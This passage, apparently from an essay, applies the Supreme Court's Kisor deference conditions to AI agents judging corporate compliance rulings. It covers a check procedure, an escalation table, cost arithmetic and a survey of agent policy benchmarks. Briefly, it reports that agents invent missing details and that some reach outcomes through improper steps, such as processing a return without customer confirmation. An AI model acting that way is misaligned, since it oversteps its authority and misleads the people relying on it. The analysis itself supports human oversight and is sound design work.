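If the justices overruled *Kisor* because lower courts couldn't apply it consistently, the company should take that reason much more seriously. Judges have written arguments from both sides and law clerks to help them. An agent reading a disclosure form usually has only a few lines from one side, so it is unlikely to do better at applying the conditions that gave judges trouble.

Gorsuch's complaint about bias also applies in part. He objected that Auer deference favors the government, "the most powerful of parties", in lawsuits. Inside a company, deference favors the compliance team over the buyer who wants her conference pass, and she may be unable to persuade the agent with any argument about "fair value". The company can correct for this by letting her appeal to someone, such as the policy owner or an ethics panel, who reads the policy afresh and has no reason to defer to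 the compliance team just because the agent did.

Gorsuch's most troublesome criticism for a company is that an agency can use interpretations to avoid the procedure for amending a regulation. A federal agency must publish a proposal and consider public comments before it amends a regulation, but it can issue an interpretation without doing either. If judges have to accept the interpretation, he argued, the agency has in effect amended the regulation. Beaird's lawyer, Kevin Page, made the same argument about the Sentencing Commission. He asked why Congress would require public comment, a 180-day review and four commissioners' votes for each new guideline if the Commission could get the same result by rewriting a note.

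Kagan replied that an interpretation binds nobody by itself, because a court always decides whether to accept it. Gorsuch called that "linguistic hocus-pocus", and inside a company he would have a point. The board votes on the gifts policy, perhaps after weeks of drafts, while the chief compliance officer can publish a register entry in an afternoon. Once every agent has adopted the entry on speakers' passes, it prevents buyers from accepting them just as a ban by the board would.

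Keeping rulings within the range of reasonable readings limits how far such an entry can go, but it doesn't give the board a say. The board could review the register once a year and vote on the most important entries. If it agrees that a talk given on company time isn't fair value, it can write that into the definition of a gift, and the agents can then follow a clear rule instead of deferring to a ruling.

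## Applying the conditions in order

Judges often skip conditions when they defer under *Kisor*, so an AI agent needs a fixed procedure. The procedure proposed here applies the conditions in the order a judge would and specifies the result if each one fails. Nobody appears to have tried the whole procedure.

### The procedure

The agent needs the facts of the case, the compliance ruling, and the policy in force with its earlier versions and approval papers. It also needs the document that gives someone the power to interpret the policy, and the company's records of past rulings, approvals and notices. Without the policy's text it should stop, because it would have nothing to compare the ruling with. Otherwise it works through these questions:

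1. What could the policy mean here? The agent reads the policy without looking at the ruling, and saves every reading a careful employee could defend, with the passages that support it. If only one reading survives, that is what the policy means for this kind of case.
2. Is the ruling one of those readings? The agent compares the ruling's result and its reasons with the saved list. If nothing matches, it goes back to the documents once more in case it missed a reading.
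3. Is the ruling an official position? The register entry should name an issuer with power to interpret this policy. It should also be in force and cover this kind of case.
4. Does the question call on the compliance team's expertise? The agent identifies what would settle the ambiguity, then uses the charter and old tickets to find the department that deals with it.
5. Does the ruling reflect fair and considered judgment? The agent looks up who asked for it and when, who gains from it, and whether its reasons address the policy's words.
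6. Would this use of the ruling cause unfair surprise? The agent compares the date of the ruling with the dates of earlier rulings and approvals, and of whatever the affected people did.
7. If the ruling has passed every check, the agent adopts it for the cases it covers and records its findings.

One copy of the agent can check official position, expertise and judgment once and store the result for the others, because these are facts about the ruling. The saved readings apply to a whole kind of case, such as speakers' passes, until the board amends the policy. The agent has to check for unfair surprise each time, because that depends on what it is about to do.

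A company may want to begin with the register lookup because it takes almost no work. It can do so if the program reports only whether the entry is official and withholds the ruling's text until the agent has saved its readings.

### When a check fails

A ruling that fails one of the Supreme Court's conditions keeps only persuasive weight. The agent must also decide whether to comply in the meantime, so the table lists two results for each failure, one for the policy's meaning and one for the case.

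| What the agent finds | What it treats as the policy's meaning | What it does now | Whom it asks or tells |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ruling passes every check | The ruling, which it adopts | Applies the ruling | Nobody, beyond the log |
| The ruling is stricter than any reasonable reading | The policy's text | Complies provisionally | Reports the doubt to the policy owner |
| The ruling is looser than any reasonable reading | The policy's text | Holds the action | Asks the policy owner |
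| The ruling isn't official | Its own best reading, with the ruling as persuasive only | Complies in the case at hand if the ruling is stricter; if looser, acts only where its own reading already allows it | Asks the compliance team for a general ruling |
| The question belongs to another department | Its own best reading, with the ruling as persuasive at most | Complies if the ruling is stricter, holds if looser | Asks that department |
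| The record casts doubt on the judgment behind the ruling | Its own best reading, with the ruling as persuasive only | Complies if the ruling is stricter, holds if looser | Asks the policy owner to confirm |
| The ruling would cause unfair surprise | The ruling for new cases, the earlier position for old ones | Holds any penalty or recovery | Asks the policy owner |
| The agent can't tell whether the policy is ambiguous | Nothing settled yet | Complies if the ruling is stricter, holds if looser | Asks the policy owner |

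An agent that asked whenever it felt unsure would send the policy owner too many questions. *DiscernBench* (2026) tests whether agents in institutions cooperate, refuse or escalate. Its prompt tells them to escalate only when a case needs review, formal approval, higher authority or human oversight, and not merely because it is serious, difficult or uncertain. Most rows of the table fit that rule, since the question goes to someone with authority the agent lacks. The last row doesn't quite fit, because the agent asks out of uncertainty, but adopting a ruling affects every later case and shouldn't rest on a guess.

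The opposite error, asking too little, may be more common. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews earlier tests of when models ask questions. In one, ten models consistently asked too little, and the problem got worse as conversations went on. In another, agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them. Giving the agent a table of when to ask should therefore work better than instructing it to ask when in doubt.

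### Stricter rulings and looser ones

Before following a doubtful ruling, the agent should ask whether doing so would break the policy if the ruling were wrong. Following a stricter ruling usually wouldn't. The gifts policy limits what employees may accept but doesn't require them to accept anything, so a buyer who declines a permitted conference pass breaks no rule. If the policy owner later rejects the ruling, the company can apologize and let her go to the next conference.

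If the agent followed a looser ruling, it would itself approve what the board had forbidden. Approvals are also hard to reverse once the buyer has drunk the wine. A mistaken refusal tends to come to light because the employee who wanted the pass complains, but a mistaken approval pleases everyone directly involved, so nobody reports it. The agent's question to the policy owner may be the only chance to catch the mistake.

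The rule has exceptions. A stricter ruling can break a promise in the policy. If the expenses policy guarantees repayment within 30 days and the compliance team rules that the agent must wait for the vendor to confirm each receipt, waiting could break that guarantee. Complying can also be impossible to undo in practice, for example when the conference is tomorrow. The agent should then ask at once and tell the buyer why she is waiting. A demand that employees repay the cost of old passes is also strict, but it takes money from people who already had approval, so the agent puts it on hold.

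An agent can sometimes act on a looser ruling before anyone confirms it. If the organizer accepts returned passes until August, the agent could approve a pass in June on condition that the buyer returns it if the policy owner disagrees. That only works if someone remembers to ask for the pass back, so the agent should set a date to follow up.

### A ruling that passes and a ruling that fails

Suppose a buyer discloses in June that a vendor has offered her a free $600 pass to speak at a conference on a Tuesday in September. The agent again finds two reasonable readings of "fair value in return", and 12 of its 20 answers favor the buyer.

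The agent then opens the register and finds the chief compliance officer's entry from May, which matches the reading that goes against the buyer. The entry is an official position on a subject within her team's expertise. The ticket system shows that a buyer asked for a general ruling in March, when nobody's pass was in dispute, and her reasons address the words "fair value". This buyer hasn't accepted the pass or paid for a flight.

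So the agent adopts the ruling and refuses the pass, although most of its own answers had allowed it. When another buyer discloses a free seat for a panel discussion the following week, the agent starts from the ruling.

Now suppose the register is empty, and the agent finds this line on a compliance FAQ page: "Speakers may keep their passes if the talk lasts at least 30 minutes." The buyer's talk will last 45 minutes. The ruling is consistent with reading the policy to mean that a talk can count as fair value. The policy never mentions 30 minutes, but length is a rough but reasonable measure of a talk's worth, so the ruling falls narrowly within the range of reasonable readings.

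The reading then fails the official-position check. A regional compliance manager wrote the page, the charter gives her no power to interpret the policy, and the footer describes the page as general guidance only. The agent could stop there, but it will have to ask someone anyway, so it checks the remaining conditions to put all its doubts in one message. The subject is within the team's expertise. However, the page history shows that the manager added the line the day after her deputy accepted a speaking slot, and she gave no reasons. Unfair surprise isn't a problem, because nobody loses anything they relied on.

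The FAQ line therefore has persuasive weight at most, and hardly any because it gives no reasons. The agent's own answers, split 12 to 8, don't settle the question either. Since the line is lenient, the agent holds the approval and asks the policy owner, who can deal with both the missing authority and the awkward date. The conference is three months away, so waiting does the buyer little harm.

### What it costs to require every condition

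A check will sometimes reject a sound ruling, meaning one that meets the conditions. Suppose the agent applies five checks to each ruling: range of reasonable readings, official position, expertise, judgment and surprise. If each check passes 90% of sound rulings and the checks' mistakes are independent, 59% of sound rulings (0.9⁵) will pass all five. The agent would doubt the other 41%, even though each check looks fairly accurate by itself.

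The mistakes probably wouldn't be independent. Mistakes with a common cause, such as a badly kept register, would tend to fall on the same rulings, so more than 59% of sound rulings would pass. The share could range from 50%, if the mistakes always fell on different rulings, to 90%, if they always fell on the same ones.

Whether checking is worthwhile depends on what it prevents. Let $u$ be the share of rulings that are unsound, $c$ the share of those that the checks catch, and $f$ the share of sound rulings that fail a check by mistake. Let $k$ be the cost of checking one ruling and $q$ the cost of querying one. Checking pays if the loss from a wrong ruling, $L$, satisfies

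$$L > \frac{k + (1-u)\,f\,q}{u\,c}.$$

The fraction divides the average cost of checking a ruling, including needless queries about sound ones, by the chance that a ruling is unsound and the agent catches it.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of rulings are unsound, the checks catch 80% of those, running all the checks costs $5 a ruling, and each query costs $30 in staff time and delay. Needless queries add about $11.70 a ruling, for a total of about $16.70. Since 4% of all rulings are both unsound and caught, checking saves money only when a wrong ruling would cost more than about $417 plus the $30 query that exposes it. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

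| Assumption changed | Cost of checking, per ruling | Checking pays if a wrong ruling costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| None | $16.70 | $417 |
| 1% of rulings are unsound | $17.20 | $2,145 |
| 20% of rulings are unsound | $14.80 | $93 |
| The checks catch 40% of unsound rulings | $16.70 | $834 |
| A query costs $100 | $43.90 | $1,098 |
| Each check passes 98% of sound rulings | $7.70 | $193 |
| Software runs two of the checks and passes 99% | $13.10 | $328 |

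The share of unsound rulings is the most important figure in this table and the one a company is least likely to know. A company with a careful compliance team could reasonably skip the checks for small matters. Letting ordinary software check the register and compare dates is an easy improvement that raises the share of sound rulings that pass from 59% to 71%.

The threshold applies to a ruling across all the cases where the agent would use it. If the agent would use a register entry on 60 passes, a mistake costing $7 a pass is enough to justify checking the entry. An analyst's chat message about one $60 gift basket doesn't justify a check, and the agent can comply with the message without adopting its reading of the policy. For low-stakes cases in between, the agent can treat a ruling that fails a check as persuasive and skip the query.

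The 80% catch rate also overstates how well the checks work. Suppose an unsound ruling has one defect, which the relevant check spots 70% of the time. The other four checks would still stop 34% of such rulings by accident, as they do with sound ones, bringing the overall catch rate to 80%. The policy owner would then receive some unsound rulings with the wrong objection attached, and might confirm them.

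### Gates and weights

A company could avoid many false alarms by treating the conditions as weighted factors and adopting any ruling that scores well enough overall. The opinions in *Kisor* offer some support for this design and some for requiring every condition. The majority wrote that the limits on deference are "not susceptible to any rigid test". Roberts, who gave that part of the opinion its fifth vote, called them "prerequisites", which suggests that a reading must meet them all. Gorsuch criticized the new doctrine as "multi-factored".

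With the same invented figures, suppose the agent adopts any ruling that passes at least four of the five checks. It then adopts 92% of sound rulings, and checking costs only about $7.30 a ruling. But a ruling with one defect is stopped only if it fails a second check, usually by accident, so the catch rate for these rulings drops from 80% to about 26%. Checking is then worthwhile only when more than $571 is at stake, a higher threshold than when all five are required. The four-of-five rule does better against rulings with more defects, and would catch about 61% of those with two.

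The $1,000 gift limit for "strategic vendors" shows the problem more clearly than the arithmetic does. The chief compliance officer could sign the limit, publish it, give thoughtful reasons and apply it only to future gifts. If so, it would pass four of the five checks, and the agent would adopt a limit ten times the board's.

It makes more sense for the agent to treat some conditions as strict requirements and weigh the others together. The agent should always require that the policy's words allow the reading and that whoever issued it had the authority to do so, and it should never apply a ruling where that would cause unfair surprise. The Supreme Court stated these limits firmly, and a ruling that fails one can't make up for it by doing well on other conditions. The agent can weigh expertise and judgment together, since the Court treated expertise as a matter of degree. A ruling at the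 edge of the compliance team's subject deserves more trust if the team consulted the right department and explained its choice, and less if the team rushed it.

### How well agents follow written policies

Current benchmarks measure how well agents follow policies that someone else has already interpreted, but they don't measure these error rates. The best-known ones derive from τ-bench, a 2024 test from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. In τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer and looks up and changes records in a database. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes τ-bench's policies as explicit rules, such as refund conditions and change fees. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), every task in τ²-bench, the 2025 successor, requires the agent either to refuse a request that violates the policy or to make the right change.

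Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge* reports that leading models now routinely succeed on the first try more than 80% of the time on the airline, retail and telecom tasks. Sierra therefore built a harder test in 2026 around a fictional bank with 698 documents. A typical task requires information from about 19 of them. In one task, a customer disputes a transaction and wants a higher credit limit, and the agent has to notice that the two policies interact and that the order of the steps matters.

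The best model at the March launch, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of these tasks on the first try. Giving agents the right documents raised the best score only to about 40%, so search was only part of the difficulty. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4%, and it succeeded four times out of four on 20.6% of tasks. If its failures had been random, it would have done so on only about 2% of tasks. The model therefore solves some tasks reliably and others hardly ever, which is another reason to doubt that errors are independent. More recent models do better. On Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent run of the banking tasks, Qwen3.8 Max leads at 51.3%, with Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 less than a point behind.

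*AutomationBench*, built on workflow patterns from the software company Zapier, tests whether agents follow layered business rules among irrelevant and sometimes misleading records. The best models scored below 10% when it came out. Artificial Analysis runs a 657-task version that gives partial credit for completed objectives but no credit for a task in which the agent violates a guardrail. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% on this version in September 2026. It completed every objective without a violation on only 41.6% of the tasks, so the higher figure overstates how often its work was fully compliant.

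An agent can also reach the right result through improper steps, for instance by processing a return without the customer's confirmation. *CXBench* (2026) scores the process separately from the outcome, using fixed checks on authority and the order of steps. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) counts a trial as a strict success only if the outcome, steps taken, practical viability and policy compliance all pass.

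Most of these tests assume that the policy has one correct application. Cao (2026) checked that assumption for τ²-bench in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* and found 17 places in the airline and retail policies where a competent agent could defend more than one action. These ambiguities affected 7 of the 50 airline tasks. GPT-5 succeeded in 32.1% of attempts at those seven and 64.5% at the rest, while two other models scored only about five points lower on the seven. In one task, agents withheld compensation because they read a clause as allowing it only after a change or cancellation. The answer key used the more lenient reading, and all 12 attempts failed.

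Seven tasks with four attempts per model is a small sample, and Cao's comparison can't fully rule out that the tasks were hard in other ways. But Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* also reports known faults, including contradictory policies, in 24 of the original benchmark's 50 airline tasks. The retail policies in τ²-bench were ambiguous in two places as well, but this didn't affect scores because the software blocked the disputed actions. A company can similarly make its payment system reject any gift above $100 unless someone with authority has granted an exception.

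*DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 400 scenarios built from unclear passages in Amazon's returns policy, such as what counts as "unused". There were seven possible outcomes, including a full refund, a partial refund, a denial and a referral to a human. All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of scenarios. When the same model was run repeatedly on a subset, its runs agreed between 28.6% and 69.5% of the time, depending on the model. These figures probably overstate how inconsistent models would be on a yes-or-no decision about a conference pass, because the test allowed seven outcomes and used fairly old models, including GPT-4.1. People who judged some of the same tasks also disagreed substantially.

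When Borkakoty and colleagues also gave the agents a fixed rule for each ambiguity, the agents' policy-adherence scores rose by 0.26 on a five-point scale. This is modest evidence that rulings help agents, at least when the rulings can be trusted, but the agents didn't have to decide whether to trust them.

None of these benchmarks appears to test that decision. They score whether an agent followed the policy or made the right change, and a refused pass looks the same in a database whether the agent adopted the ruling or merely complied with it. To tell the difference, a test needs another case, such as the panel seat, that the ruling covers only if the agent has adopted it. A company could build such a test from its old rulings by leaving some intact and planting a defect in others, such as a signature from someone without authority or a date just after a complaint. It would then give the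 agent each ruling's original case and a related one. The results would replace the invented 90% and 80% with measured figures.

### Leaving reasons for a person to check

The Supreme Court could tell that the Federal Circuit had skipped the hard work of interpreting the regulation in Kisor's case because the lower court had written down why it deferred. If an agent records only "ruling adopted", a reviewer can't tell from the record whether it made the same mistake.

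The agent should log the readings it saved before it opened the ruling, with the passages that support each one. It should also log the register entry's number and the finding at each check, with the record that supports that finding. Finally, it should log which reading it would have chosen without the ruling, what it did, and whom it asked.

References to records are more useful here than a fluent explanation, because the explanation may not match the decision. Borkakoty and colleagues found that agents followed the policy less well in their final decisions than during the conversation, especially where it was unclear which conditions an "and" or an "or" joined. A reviewer who reads only the conversation could miss this. If the log records that the chief compliance officer signed entry 14 in May, anyone can check that entry.

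Because nobody will read every log, the policy owner should see each looser ruling that the agent adopted and each one that raised doubts about judgment. Those doubts concern named colleagues, so the log should record only dates and reporting lines and limit who can see them. She also needs a random sample of the rulings that passed every test, because the unsound rulings that the agent missed are among them. On the invented figures, fewer than 2 in 100 adopted rulings would be unsound. Most people stop looking closely after reading fifty good rulings, so it would help to mix in a few with planted defects.

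Her corrections can improve the agent's reading of the policy. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (*PolicyBank*, 2026) deliberately left gaps in the policies of an existing benchmark. Agents whose memory treated the policy text as fixed almost never succeeded on the affected tasks. An agent that revised its understanding after corrective feedback closed up to 82% of the performance gap with a human who knew what the policy was meant to require.

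For a company, the drawback is that employees can't read corrections that stay in the agent's memory, and the board never voted on them. A policy owner who corrects decisions one at a time may also contradict herself. Cao found such a contradiction in τ³-bench, the next version of the benchmark. Its maintainers revised all seven of the affected airline tasks without changing the policy, and they gave opposite answers to two tasks that depended on the same clause. One added sentence in the policy would have settled both. Similarly, a policy owner who corrects the agent twice about "fair value" should ask the board to add a sentence to the policy that settles the question.
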